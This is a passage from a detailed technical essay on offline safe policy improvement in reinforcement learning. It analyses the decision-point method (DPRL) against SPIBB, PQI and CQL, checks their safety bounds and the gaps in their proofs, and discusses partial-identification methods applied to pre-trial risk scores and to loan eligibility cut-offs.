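A mistake here would have little effect on average. If treatment 2 in fact succeeded 80% of the time in D and treatment 1 succeeded 70% of the time, dropping treatment 2 would lower the success rate there by 0.6 percentage points. But it could seriously harm some patients. Doctors may have given treatment 2 to people who cannot tolerate treatment 1, and if the record doesn't include that, "always treatment 1" would be dangerous for them.

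The variant Π≤b-SPIBB also drops treatment 2 in D, and it treats the other three states as DPRL does. The two methods differ when a rare action has a high estimated value and a well-observed action also beats the state's average. Laroche and colleagues give an example with four actions valued at 1, 2, 3 and 4, where the state's average is 2.6 and the actions valued at 1 and 4 have too few observations. DPRL gives all the probability to the action valued at 3, the only well-observed one above the average. Both versions of SPIBB keep the action valued at 4 at its current probability of 20%. If the estimates are right, the expected value is 3.0 under DPRL and SPIBB and 3.2 under the variant.

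DPRL preserves current practice in the states where it defers. At a decision point, it replaces current practice with one action for everyone. This makes the output easy to read, but it ends every rare practice there, including any that looked promising, and some of the practices it ends may have been good.

### Returns that pass through rare states

To estimate V̂(s), DPRL takes every patient record that visits state s, adds up the discounted rewards from the first visit to the end of the record, and averages these sums. It computes Q̂(s, a) the same way, but starts each sum at the first time the record shows action a in state s.

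States that are too rare to be decision points still provide information this way. Suppose the 200 patients who got treatment 2 in state A developed 100 different complications, with two patients in each. Two patients provide almost no information about a complication. But if every outcome is between 0 and 1, the average over all 200 patients has a standard error of at most 0.035, no matter how many different complications they developed. Sharma and colleagues call such averages "trajectory-based value estimates".

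The average is correct for future patients only if the doctors keep making the later decisions as before, which they do wherever DPRL defers. If the new policy also changes a later decision, the logged returns no longer predict what will happen, because they include the effect of the doctors' old choice at that point.

The averages also leave some data unused. If a thousand patients who started in other states passed through one of the complications, their outcomes would help to predict what happens after it. An average over the records that visited A leaves those patients out. A learner that models every state can use them, but it then depends on its estimates for all the rare states.

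### Planning across the deferred states

To take later changes into account, DPRL builds a *semi-Markov decision process*, a decision process in which the time between one decision and the next can vary. Its only states are the decision points. The learner

1. marks the first visit to each decision point in every record;
2. treats the stretch from one marked visit to the next as a single jump, labelled with the action the doctors took at its start;
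3. records the jump's length k in steps and the discounted sum of the rewards along the way;
4. averages over all jumps that start with the same action in the same state.

P̃(s′ | s, a) is the share of jumps from state s with action a that end in s′, and γ̃(s, a, s′) is the average of γᵏ over the jumps that end there. R̃(s, a) is the average reward collected during a jump from s with action a.

Now suppose that patients return for further treatment and that γ = 0.9. Of the patients who got treatment 2 in A, 100 reach D at the next visit, and another 50 pass through C and reach D at the second visit. The average discount for the jump from A to D is (100 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.81)/150 = 0.87. The new process omits state C but still accounts for it through the length of the 50 longer jumps and any reward the patients earned in C while the doctors chose their treatment.

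The learner then runs policy iteration, which alternates between calculating a policy's values and improving the policy. It starts with the allowed action that has the highest Q̂ in each decision point. In every round it computes the values V of the present choices and switches each decision point to the allowed action with the highest

R̃(s, a) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) · γ̃(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over the decision points s′. It stops when the values no longer change.

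Planning can change which treatment DPRL chooses. Suppose a state has two allowed treatments, with estimated values of 0.60 and 0.58, and a third, poorer treatment that pulls the average below both. After the first treatment, patients go to states where the doctors make every decision. After the second, they all reach state A at the next visit, where the new policy raises the success rate from 0.624 to 0.72. This adds 0.9 × 0.096 = 0.086 to the second treatment's value, bringing it to 0.67, so DPRL chooses it.

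However, before planning, the learner uses the current policy's values to decide which actions to allow. If the second treatment had an estimate of 0.53 in a state with an average of 0.55, DPRL would exclude it permanently, even though it would be worth 0.62 when combined with the change in A, more than the first treatment. The algorithm excludes such combinations because its guarantee relies on each adopted action having a non-negative estimated advantage over the doctors' present decisions.

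The printed formulas also omit jumps that don't end in another decision point. If 200 patients got treatment 2 in A and 150 of them later reached D, while the other 50 reached no further decision point, the formula puts the probability of reaching D at 1 instead of 0.75. The planning step ignores those 50 patients and everything that happened to them. A death after the last decision point would have no effect on the plan, although it does lower Q̂ and V̂. Because the probabilities of moving to another decision point always add up to 1, patients in the estimated process never leave it.

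Adding an end state that every record reaches would fix this. Zhang and colleagues used a similar design in 2021, in which the last step of each compressed record led to one state for patients who survived and another for those who died. When patients left a region and came back within three time steps, the learner could treat such loops as a way to "freeze time" and avoid any final outcome, so the program split regions where these returns were frequent.

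The gap may not have affected the small test problem with PQI described below, because every path in it ends in the same final state, which can qualify as a decision point. It would matter a great deal in a hospital's records. The pseudocode also has a smaller error. It counts the reward earned on arrival at a decision point twice, once in the jump that ends there and once in the jump that starts there. Anyone who implements DPRL from the paper should correct both the gap and the double counting.

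### Two problems designed to defeat other methods

Sharma and colleagues built two small simulated problems specifically to show how PQI, CQL and SPIBB can fail. The results therefore show that these failures are possible, but not how often they would occur in practice.

The first is a "forest" that starts with a choice of three actions. One leads into many parallel chains of states with good outcomes, and another leads into similar chains with bad outcomes. The third leads down a single middle path, which is risk-free but mediocre, and the current policy takes it most of the time. The records therefore contain very few visits to any particular state in the good or bad chains.

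Suppose 200 records enter the good forest and spread over fifty chains, so that about four follow each chain. If PQI's cut-off is more than four records, PQI doesn't count the good outcomes inside the forest and stays on the middle road. Lowering the cut-off would let those outcomes count, but according to Sharma and colleagues it may also lead the learner to take the risky action. DPRL avoids this trade-off because it averages the 200 returns instead of valuing each chain separately. In their simulations, PQI's average result over the worst 5% of runs stayed poor even with relatively large datasets.

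Liu and colleagues had likewise introduced PQI with test problems that its predecessors failed, running each method 100 times on two small environments. In one, SPIBB with an estimated current policy found the best policy less often as the dataset grew, because rare events began to appear in the data and SPIBB relied on estimates from a handful of cases. It recovered when the dataset was very large. PQI avoided the problem by assigning those cases no value, but the same caution makes it undervalue the good forest.

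The second problem has ten actions. Eight have extremely low values, but this is hard to see from the data. The other two are the best action and a mediocre one that the current policy takes most of the time.

In an invented example, a log contains 1,000 decisions: 820 with the common action, which always earns 0.6, 60 with the best action, which always earns 0.8, and 15 with each of eight risky actions. A risky action earns 1.5 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 with probability 0.1, for an average of −0.65. A given risky action has a 21% chance of showing no loss in 15 tries, and there is an 84% chance that at least one of the eight shows none. A learner with no protection would then choose a risky action with no recorded loss.

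The penalty in CQL, which Kumar and colleagues weight by α, cannot separate the best action from a risky one that got lucky. In the one-step version described earlier, CQL multiplies an action's current share by a factor that grows with its estimated value. A risky action with a flawless record therefore gains by a larger factor than the best action, whatever α is. A large α keeps the policy close to the current one, so it mostly takes the common action, while a small α moves it to the risky action.

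SPIBB with N∧ = 50 keeps each of the eight risky actions at its 1.5% share, so 12% of decisions remain risky. It moves the rest to the best action, for a true average of about 0.63, which is better than the current policy's 0.46 but well short of 0.8. DPRL excludes all eight risky actions because of their counts. Even if all eight looked flawless, the state's estimated average would be only 0.72, so the best action passes both conditions and DPRL always chooses it. In the actual simulations, Sharma and colleagues found that neither CQL nor SPIBB consistently learned a safe policy.

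DPRL's success here depends on the best action having enough observations. With 40 instead of 60, DPRL couldn't choose it. It would prescribe the common action or, if lucky records among the risky actions had pushed the state's average above 0.6, defer and leave all eight in use. Sharma and colleagues say themselves that the two problems show the conditions that suit DPRL especially well, namely a current policy with systematic mistakes and a setting where the learner doesn't have to act everywhere. (Their tests on a grid world and on Atari games come later, with the choice of threshold.)

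### Continuous states

Measurements such as blood pressure or lactate rarely take exactly the same values twice, so almost every patient would be in a state of their own and no action would reach the threshold. The continuous version, DPRL-C, counts similar states instead. When a new patient arrives in state s, the program

1. finds all logged states within a distance r of s, and returns DEFER if there are no more than N∧ of them;
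2. averages the returns from these neighbours to get V̂(s), and the returns of those who received action a to get Q̂(s, a);
3. allows an action if at least N∧ neighbours received it and Q̂(s, a) ≥ V̂(s);
4. returns the allowed action with the highest Q̂, or DEFER if there is none.

The program learns no formula for the values, so it needs the whole log every time it makes a recommendation. A hospital would have to keep its training records available wherever the tool runs. A ball tree, which groups nearby points, makes the search fast. For K logged states, building the tree takes time proportional to K log K, and finding a neighbour takes time proportional to log K. The tree does not reduce storage. Sharma and colleagues suggest keeping a small representative subset of the data, but they have not tested this.

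DPRL-C works out its answer for one patient at a time, so it doesn't produce a list of decision points either. A clinician can look through the 19 regions of Zhang and colleagues before anyone uses them. To review DPRL-C in advance, the hospital has to run it on a sample of patients and hope the sample covers the cases that matter.

A small radius r keeps the neighbours similar to the patient, but few actions reach the threshold, so the program defers often. A large r produces more decision points but averages over people who may respond differently. In the hospital example, a radius wide enough to merge states B and D would give treatment 2 fifty patients, just enough to meet the threshold. Treatment 2 succeeded 80% of the time in B and 55% in D, but its average in the merged group would be 0.60, below the overall average of 0.63. DPRL-C would therefore prescribe treatment 1 for everyone,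 and the merge would hide the only sign that patients in B might do better on treatment 2.

The distance measure determines which states count as similar. Ordinary Euclidean distance treats a three-year difference in age the same as a 3 mmol/L difference in lactate, though three years usually matter little and a rise in lactate from 1 to 4 mmol/L can mean a patient is in danger. In their study of low blood pressure, Sharma and colleagues used weights from earlier research, such as 15 for lactate and 3 for creatinine. Different weights would change each patient's neighbours and could turn a recommendation into a deferral or the reverse. Sharma and colleagues propose trying other measures, such as bisimulation distance, which treats two states as close if they lead to similar rewards and next states.

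The neighbour count can also overstate the evidence. The proof for DPRL-C uses only the first neighbouring state from each record, but in practice Sharma and colleagues include all of them to make the averages less noisy. Their training data for the blood-pressure study had 28,944 time steps from 500 patients, or about 58 per patient. If one patient's condition barely changed and the treatment stayed the same, that patient alone could supply the fifty neighbours the threshold required. All fifty returns would then reflect the same outcome. Counting patients instead of time steps would prevent this, but the algorithm would return DEFER for more states.

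DPRL-C also has no planning step. Its Q̂ assumes that the doctors make every later decision, even those the program will change. In the planning example above, it would choose the treatment valued at 0.60 and miss the one worth 0.67 once state A improves. With exact estimates, this shortcut could never make the policy worse than the current one, because replacing decisions with actions of non-negative advantage cannot lower the expected return, even when several replacements affect the same patient. But it does make the improvement smaller, and the reduction is likely to be largest where one treatment decision strongly affects the next, as in intensive care. Sharma and colleagues leave multi-step planning with continuous states to future work.

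## What the decision-point guarantee certifies

Sharma and colleagues prove a limit on how much DPRL can lose compared with current practice. Write V_max for the largest possible return, with zero as the smallest, and C(N∧) for the number of state-action pairs observed at least N∧ times (this C has nothing to do with state C). Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(new policy) ≥ ρ(current policy) − (V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( ln(C(N∧)/δ) / N∧ )

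The term after the minus sign caps the loss. It serves as the allowance ζ in the definition of safe policy improvement, and it shrinks as the threshold rises.

At N∧ = 50, four state-treatment pairs in the hospital's table have enough patients: both treatments in state A, and treatment 1 in B and in D. Each patient gets one treatment, so γ = 0, and a success counts as 1, so V_max = 1. With δ = 0.05, the cap is √(ln 80 / 50) = 0.30. DPRL's estimated gain in success rate was 0.051, from 0.623 to 0.674, but the theorem guarantees only that the rate will not fall below about 0.33.

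The formula does not use patients' outcomes, so if all 200 patients on treatment 2 in state A had recovered, the estimated gain would be far larger but the cap would still be 0.30. Because the cap is always positive, the theorem limits a loss but cannot certify a gain. Sharma and colleagues call the result a safe policy improvement, which is correct under the usual definition that allows a limited loss. Sawarni and colleagues use the same term for improving on the current policy with high probability, which Theorem 1 does not show.

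### The proof

The first step is the *performance difference lemma*, which turns the difference between two policies into a sum of advantages:

ρ(new policy) − ρ(current policy) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The expectation is over patients treated under the new policy, and A is the advantage over the current policy. Each advantage is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present state, with both values taken under the current policy. Adding up the advantages along a patient's path cancels every value except the first, which leaves the new policy's return minus the current policy's value at the start.

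In the hospital the sum has a single term, and averaging the estimated advantages in A and D over all patients gives the 0.051.

States where DPRL defers add nothing to the loss, however little data they have, because the doctors' own mixture of treatments has an average advantage of zero. In state B, for example, the estimated advantage is +0.29 for the ten patients given treatment 2 and −0.01 for the 290 given treatment 1, so the total is zero.

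The third step limits the error for each allowed pair. It uses McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any quantity calculated from many independent observations when no single observation can change it much. Q̂ and V̂ share some returns, so the proof splits each record at the first time the action occurs and treats the pieces as independent. The probability that a pair's true advantage lies more than ε below its estimate is then at most

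exp(−ε² · N∧ / V_max²)

DPRL allows an action only if its estimated advantage is at least zero, so the same expression limits the probability that an allowed action's true advantage is below −ε.

Finally, by the *union bound*, the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. With four pairs and ε = 0.30, each pair has at most a 1.25% chance of an error that large, so the chance of at least one such error is at most 5%. Setting C(N∧) times the expression above equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root in the theorem. The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from the lemma, because a loss of ε at every step adds up to ε/(1 − γ).

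The argument proves more than the theorem states. It limits the loss in every state, not only on average, so the success rate should not fall by more than 0.30 for any group of patients in the hospital. The limit also holds whichever allowed action DPRL picks, so the mistakes in the printed planning formulas can lead DPRL to a worse allowed action without breaking the guarantee.

### A rule that would certify a gain

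Two simplifications in the proof discard useful information. It replaces each estimated advantage with zero, and it treats every pair as if it had only N∧ observations. Keeping the actual numbers gives, for each allowed pair,

true advantage ≥ Â(s, a) − V_max · √( ln(C(N∧)/δ) / n(s, a) )

where Â is the estimated advantage. The right-hand side is a lower confidence bound. For treatment 2 in state A it is 0.096 − 0.148 = −0.052, and for treatment 1 in D it is 0.009 − 0.085 = −0.076. Weighting these by the shares of patients in A and D limits the hospital's loss to about 0.05 instead of 0.30, with the same data and the same policy.

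To certify a gain, the learner can change the policy at a state only if this lower confidence bound on the advantage is above zero, and defer otherwise. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds hold, so every change has a positive true advantage and adds a positive term to the lemma's sum. The factor 1/(1 − γ) does not affect the test because it is positive and cannot change the sign of the sum.

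Under this rule DPRL would defer everywhere in the hospital. State A would need about 476 patients on treatment 2, instead of 200, to avoid deferral with the same estimated advantage.

That is more caution than the data call for. With one decision per patient, McDiarmid's inequality gives a smaller margin,

V_max · √( ½ · ln(C(N∧)/δ) · (1/n(s, a) − 1/n(s)) )

where n(s) is the number of patients in the state. For treatment 2 in A the margin is 0.094, so the change passes by 0.002. The change in D still fails. McDiarmid's inequality also ignores how much the outcomes actually vary. A normal approximation, with the 5% error again divided among four pairs, puts the lower bound in A at about +0.031, or a gain of 0.016 over the whole hospital. The records do support an improvement in A, but the constants in Theorem 1's proof are too coarse to show it.

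*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* offers a precedent for requiring a gain. Keeping the current policy always has a worst-case gain of zero, so the policy the method picks cannot be worse than the current one if the true environment is among the plausible ones. However, the method can miss improvements. In one of the paper's examples, it may keep a current policy with a return of 1 although another policy would return 1 + 2ε.

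### Comparison with SPIBB's bound

For SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues prove an allowance of

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln(2·|S|·|A|·2^|S|/δ) ) − [ρ(π_SPIBB, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂)]

M̂ is the environment model estimated from the log, so the bracket is SPIBB's estimated gain. The allowance shrinks as this gain grows. If the gain exceeds the first term, the allowance is negative and the theorem certifies an improvement, which Theorem 1 for DPRL can never do.

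The appendix of the decision-point paper reprints this bound with the sign of the bracket reversed, which would give a policy with a larger estimated gain a weaker guarantee. The original proof shows that the true gain is at least the estimated gain minus the error term.

In practice the error term is so large that subtracting the estimated gain from it rarely helps. For the hospital at N∧ = 50, the error term is 2.34, and subtracting SPIBB's estimated gain of 0.048 lowers the bound on the loss only to 2.29, which is uninformative because a success rate cannot fall by more than 1.

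The gap grows with the number of states. In a problem with 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and 30 pairs that meet the threshold, DPRL's cap falls below V_max, the largest possible loss, once N∧ reaches about 640. SPIBB's error term falls below V_max only at about 253,000 observations per pair. SPIBB would need about 6.3 million observations per pair to certify a gain for a policy with an estimated gain of 0.2·V_max.

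Part of this difference comes from the definition of V_max. Laroche and colleagues use it to bound the absolute value of the return, whereas DPRL's proof depends only on the difference between the highest and lowest return. If returns run from 0 to 1, subtracting one half from all of them halves V_max in SPIBB's formula without changing which policy is better. SPIBB's requirement then drops from 253,000 to about 63,000, which is still nearly a hundred times DPRL's.

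Most of the rest comes from the term 2^|S|. SPIBB predicts the new policy's value with a model of the environment, so its proof must allow for errors in the probability of every set of next states, and 100 states form 2¹⁰⁰ such sets. DPRL's proof needs only average returns. Sharma and colleagues stress that their guarantee depends on the number of frequently observed pairs and not on the size of the state and action spaces. That is true of the formula, but the number of pairs appears inside a logarithm, so counting all 400 pairs instead of 30 would raise the 640 to only about 900.

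Laroche and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that a factor of 2 in their error bound is unnecessary. Removing it would divide the required count by four.

DPRL's cap also stays the same when records from unrelated patients are added. By contrast, the bound that Liu and colleagues proved for PQI uses a cut-off expressed as a share of the whole dataset. If a hospital adds thousands of records from other wards, a cut-off of fifty patients becomes a smaller share and the bound gets looser, even though the original patients' data haven't changed.

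None of this makes 640 a comfortable number. It is the point at which the guarantee starts to exclude anything. Lowering the cap to a tenth of V_max in the same problem would take about 64,000 observations per pair. (The cap at other thresholds, and what a higher threshold costs in missed changes, come later.)

### Checking the proof

The last line of the proof in the appendix has 2N∧ under the square root where the theorem has N∧. The exponent a few lines earlier gives N∧, so the theorem is right. Using the last line would give the hospital a cap of 0.21 instead of 0.30. That lower cap is still justified for the hospital, because the smaller margin for one-step problems is never more than V_max · √(ln(C(N∧)/δ)/(2N∧)). The appendix has no such argument for longer problems. Two earlier lines also have an inequality reversed, so they state that an allowed action's advantage is unlikely to be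 *above* −ε.

A more serious concern, which the paper does not discuss, is that the same data are used to choose the pairs and to compute their estimates. A union bound needs a list of pairs that doesn't depend on the errors the bound is meant to limit. The hospital's list meets this condition because it depends on how many patients were in each state and which treatment they got, which were settled before any outcome was known. This is like deciding to examine only coins tossed at least fifty times, before seeing how they landed.

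This reasoning fails when patients come back. Suppose 100 patients get a treatment that on average moves half of them to a healthier state, but by luck 60 get there. The extra ten may lift some action in the healthier state above the threshold. The same luck that makes the first treatment look good then also affects C(N∧) and the margin meant to cover that luck.

One repair is to apply the union bound to all |S|·|A| pairs, a list fixed before the data are collected. The count for any single pair causes no trouble, because whether a record contains the pair is determined before the return that follows it begins. In the problem with 100 states, this is the change from 640 to about 900.

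A second gap is that the proof sorts the records by whether they contain the action, then assumes that V̂ is still centred on the current policy's value. After the sorting, V̂ is centred on the value of the mixture of treatments in the log, which differs slightly from the doctors' long-run mixture. If doctors in state A give 21% of patients treatment 2 in the long run, but 20% in the log, the two values differ by about 0.001. That is negligible for the hospital, but the proof does not account for it.

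Bounding the errors of Q̂ and V̂ separately closes both gaps. With 400 averages for actions and 100 for states, the cap falls below V_max at about 1,840 observations per pair. This is nearly three times the figure from Theorem 1 but still far below SPIBB's 63,000. The advantage over SPIBB therefore remains, even though the exact constant in Theorem 1 lacks a complete proof for multi-step problems.

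The discrete algorithm has the same counting problem as DPRL-C. It counts every occurrence of a pair in the log, but the proof uses only one return from each record that contains the pair. If fifty observations come from only five patients, the margin should be more than three times as wide as the one the algorithm computes.

### The guarantee for continuous states

Theorem 2 covers DPRL-C, the version that averages over similar patients. It caps the loss at

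(V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( ln(M(r, N∧)/δ) / (2N∧) ) + 3ε_r

M(r, N∧), which replaces the count of pairs, is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the part of the data where every point has at least N∧ neighbours with the same action. ε_r is the largest difference in true action-value between two points in the same ball. The proof adds an error term of ε_r three times, once for using neighbours' returns in place of the patient's own, once for moving to the centre points of the covering, and once for moving back.

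This theorem has the same factor of 2N∧ as the appendix's last line, but its proof refers back to the discrete case, where the factor should be N∧. The term 3ε_r is also too small, because it is an error in the advantage at each step and the performance difference lemma multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ), as it does the other terms. If γ = 0.9 and similar patients may differ in true value by ε_r = 0.02, the penalty should be 0.6 instead of the printed 0.06.

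A hospital can estimate M from its data, for example with the clustering method that Sharma and colleagues suggest. Because ε_r depends on unknown true values, the hospital cannot estimate it the same way and therefore cannot tell how much a larger radius adds to the penalty.

The study of low blood pressure used a threshold of 50. With γ = 0.9, even the printed formula gives a cap of at least 1.7·V_max at that threshold for any data. Good results in that study would be evidence for the method, but this theorem could not support them.

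### Tighter bounds for SPIBB

Later work has reduced the amount of data that SPIBB's guarantee requires. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, removed the term 2^|S| by describing the environment differently. Suppose a treatment can lead to recovery, a complication or death. Their proof splits this into two yes-or-no questions: did the patient recover, and if not, was it a complication? Any number of next states can be broken up this way, so each step has at most two results. The logarithm in SPIBB's formula becomes

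ln(8·|S|²·|A|²/δ)

and the required count grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. The splitting happens only in the proof, and SPIBB itself runs as before.

In the problem with 100 states, this lowers the requirement from 253,000 to about 54,600. Wienhöft and colleagues report a tenfold reduction for around a hundred states in a similar example, but their formulas give a factor of 4.8 at that size and reach ten at about 250 states. The old formula is better for very small problems. In the four-state hospital, it gives an error term of 2.34, while the new formula gives 2.43.

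Their second bound replaces a general inequality for probability distributions with one for yes-or-no outcomes, based on the beta distribution, and is tighter still. The table below compares the counts at which each error term falls below the largest possible loss. The right-hand column gives the counts when the returns are shifted to centre on zero.

| Bound | Observations per pair | With centred returns |
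|---|---|---|
| Laroche and colleagues, SPIBB | 253,000 | 63,000 |
| Wienhöft and colleagues, first bound | 54,600 | 13,600 |
| Sharma and colleagues, Theorem 1 | 640 | 640 |
| Theorem 1 with both gaps closed | 1,840 | 1,840 |

Wienhöft and colleagues concede that their bounds still require an impractical amount of data. With 100 states, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and an allowed loss of a tenth of V_max, they need over 10 million observations per state-action pair. For their experiments, they therefore chose a threshold by hand, calculated the loss the old bound allowed there, and looked for the lower thresholds at which the new bounds allowed the same loss. On a grid task with 25 states, the beta version needed about half as much data as SPIBB to start beating the current policy. The improvement is real, but it comes from running SPIBB at a lower threshold, and the guarantee that justifies this threshold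 was already too weak to exclude much.

Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, reduce the amount of data SPIBB needs by pooling it. In many systems, the same unknown probability, such as the chance that a certain component fails, applies in several situations. If the user can list which state-action pairs share their probabilities, SPIBB can add up their counts.

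Suppose the hospital knew that treatment 2 works equally well in states B and D. Of the 50 patients who received it across the two states, 30 recovered, so the combined patient count now meets the threshold and the estimated success rate is 0.60. Treatment 1's success rates are still estimated separately, at 0.50 in B and 0.70 in D. SPIBB would then move everyone in B to treatment 2 and everyone in D to treatment 1. If the hospital were wrong about the shared success rate, patients in B could be moved to a worse treatment.

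Engelen and colleagues also remove actions that cannot be optimal under any probabilities. They compare the best result an action could lead to with the worst result the agent could secure from the same state, which requires no data. They repeated each test 1,024 times, mostly with N∧ = 200. Pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 in a grid task and a game of rock-paper-scissors, and removing actions saved about as much in two other tasks. A more exact way of removing actions was impractical because one solver took six hours on a single state-action pair and another had not finished after twelve.

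In three of the five tasks, some runs ended below the current policy, and they fell further with pooling than without it, because one unlucky estimate now affects every pair that shares it. Engelen and colleagues point out that all these losses were within the allowance and that a higher threshold reduced them. But the allowance was generous. For the 20-round rock-paper-scissors game, it was 41.36 at N∧ = 200 and 19.09 at N∧ = 1,000. If each round is worth one point, won or lost, two policies can differ by at most 40, so the allowance at N∧ = 200 would permit any possible loss.

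Neither advance carries over directly to DPRL. Its bound never contained 2^|S|, so splitting the next states would not improve it. Pooling would require a stronger assumption than it does for SPIBB, because two actions with the same probabilities may lead to different states, and the returns that DPRL averages include everything that happens to the patient afterward.

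## Deferring when more data would not settle the question

A hospital that defers in state B because only ten patients have received treatment 2 can wait for more to receive it. In other situations, waiting would not help. If a fixed rule bars patients over 80 from treatment 2, the hospital will never collect records of how the treatment works in that age group. If doctors tend to give treatment 2 to sicker patients and don't record how sick they are, more records will only give a more precise estimate of a misleading average.

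Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it exactly, and *partially identified* if such data would only narrow it to a range. A count threshold makes the learner defer for the patients over 80, because zero observations is below any threshold. It does not protect against the unrecorded illness, because the count there can be in the thousands.

### Fixed rules

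Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, deal with current policies that always prescribe the same action in the same state. They split the value of a new policy π into a part where it agrees with the current rule π_b and a part where it differs. If the outcome Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

V(π) = E[ 1{π(X) = π_b(X)} · Y ] + E[ 1{π(X) ≠ π_b(X)} · m(π(X), X) ]

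where X is the patient's state, 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and m(a, x) is the success rate of action a in state x. The records supply the outcomes for the first term but none for the second, so the analyst has to assume something about how success rates vary between patients. Write M for all the functions m that fit both the records and the assumption. The learner chooses the policy with the best worst-case gain over the current rule, the same criterion as in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. There, more data could shrink the set of plausible environments to a point, but here M keeps some width however many records there are. The current rule is again the fallback, because it never differs from itself and its second term is therefore zero under every m. The guarantee of doing no worse than now depends on M containing the truth.

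Suppose the hospital had always given treatment 2 in state A and treatment 1 in state C, and had enough records to know the exact success rates, 0.72 in A and 0.40 in C. Nobody in C has received treatment 2. The hospital assumes that treatment 2's success rates in A and C differ by no more than some limit.

| Assumed limit | Treatment 2's success rate in C | Worst-case change in C after a switch | Choice in C |
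|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | −0.40 | Keep treatment 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.32 to 1 | −0.08 | Keep treatment 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.52 to 0.92 | +0.12 | Switch to treatment 2 |

If the same limits apply to treatment 1, state A stays on treatment 2 in every row. Even with a limit of 0.20, treatment 1 could succeed at most 60% of the time in that state.

The switch in C depends on whether the limit is below 0.32, and records collected under the fixed rule cannot show whether it is. In the original table, where doctors used both treatments, treatment 2's success rates in A and C differ by 0.22. A limit of 0.20 would therefore have been slightly wrong, though the switch would still have helped. A worse mistake is possible in D, where treatment 2's success rate in the original table is only 0.55. If the rule there had been treatment 1, with its success rate of 0.70, a limit of 0.01 would have put treatment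 2 between 0.71 and 0.73 and justified a switch.

### The pre-trial study

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on whether to release arrested people before trial. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags the risk of a new violent crime if the arrestee has at least four points on a separate scale. A matrix then turns the two scores into a recommendation on bail and supervision.

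The data came from a randomized trial with 1,891 cases before one judge, who saw the assessment in 948 of them. The trial randomized whether the judge saw the assessment but not what it recommended, so every arrestee with five points received a flag. The cases in which the judge did not see the assessment still allowed Ben-Michael and colleagues to make assumptions about the *effect* of showing it, which may vary less between arrestees than the crime rate itself.

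For the violence flag's cut-off, they assumed that this effect changes by no more than a set amount per point. To set this limit, they took the largest change between neighbouring point totals in the data, 0.016 for arrestees without a flag and 0.433 for those with one, and multiplied both by a safety factor between 1 and 10. They built the bounds from an 80% confidence band to allow for sampling error. They assigned a loss of 1 to a flag and tried different losses for a violent crime.

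| Part of the assessment | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for the violence flag | Raised from 4 points to at least 6 if a violent crime costs up to 7 times as much as a flag | Small effects outside the highest point total |
| Weights behind the violence flag | Less weight on violent convictions and a violent current offence at intermediate costs; unchanged from 14 times | Relies on risk factors having separate effects that add up |
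| Scores for missed court dates and new crimes | Unchanged | Six levels, and too few combinations of risk factors and levels ever occur |
| Bail matrix, cash bail or none | Unchanged | Small, uncertain effects and few cases where the data could identify them |

More cases under the same rules would not make the two six-level scores easier to improve, but they could help with the bail matrix, where only three cases combined a new-crime score of 3 with a recommendation for cash bail.

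The higher cut-off would remove 95% of the flags. For arrestees with more than four points, seeing the assessment made the judge over 30 percentage points more likely to require cash bail, but there was no corresponding fall in violent crime among those with five points. The data could support fewer flags but not more, because of the bounds on how far each effect could change. With a safety factor of 3, the effect without a flag could change by only 0.048 per point (3 × 0.016), while the effect with a flag could change by 1.3, which is no restriction in practice. However, the 0.016 comes from arrestees with zero to three points, and the new rule depends on the effect being similarly flat at four and five. The change still held with a safety factor of 10 for costs up to 7, which makes it the best-supported result in the study.

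The new weights have weaker support. They assume that the risk factors do not interact, but tests found some evidence that they do, and a model with pairwise interactions left the flag unchanged. The safety theorem adds little at this sample size. If a violent crime and a flag reduce utility equally and δ = 0.05, the theorem allows a loss of at least 0.48 per case, while flagging every arrestee would reduce utility by 1 per case. At the 80% confidence level, this guarantee holds only with probability at least 0.75.

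The results also depend on whose costs count. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite a survey in which half the respondents thought being assaulted was as bad as between five days and six months in detention. That makes an assault between a sixth and six times as bad as a month's detention, and any ratio in that range would change the flag. They suggest that a higher ratio may be more appropriate because a flag does not amount to a month in detention. When they assigned the cost to the judge's decision instead of the flag, the uncertainty was too large to support any change.

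### Groups with different cut-offs

When a single cut-off determines who gets a benefit, the records never show how people just below it would fare with the benefit. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2026) uses the fact that different groups often have different cut-offs.

Suppose students need 600 points for a loan in one region and 500 in another. At 600 points, where both regions give loans, college enrolment is 5 percentage points lower in the strict region. At 550 points, only the lenient region gives loans, and 60% of its students enrol. If the gap between the regions with loans differs by at most 2 percentage points between 550 and 600, then 53% to 57% of the strict region's students at 550 would enrol with a loan. If 50% of them enrol now, giving them loans raises enrolment by at least 3 percentage points.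 If the gap could differ by 10 percentage points, the range would be 45% to 65%, and loans might lower enrolment. The learner adds up these worst cases over all the students whose eligibility a new cut-off would change. It considers only cut-offs between the lowest and highest already in use, because no region offers a comparison beyond those.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to a Colombian loan programme for low-income students, with 11,635 applicants from 23 departments. They needed a limit for every pair of departments, with and without a loan, or 506 in total. They estimated these limits from the data, then multiplied them by a common factor from 0 to 4. The learned cut-offs slightly increased the estimated worst-case enrolment. Some gain remained when the total number of eligible students had to stay the same, and also when the departments had to keep their order from strictest to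 most lenient.

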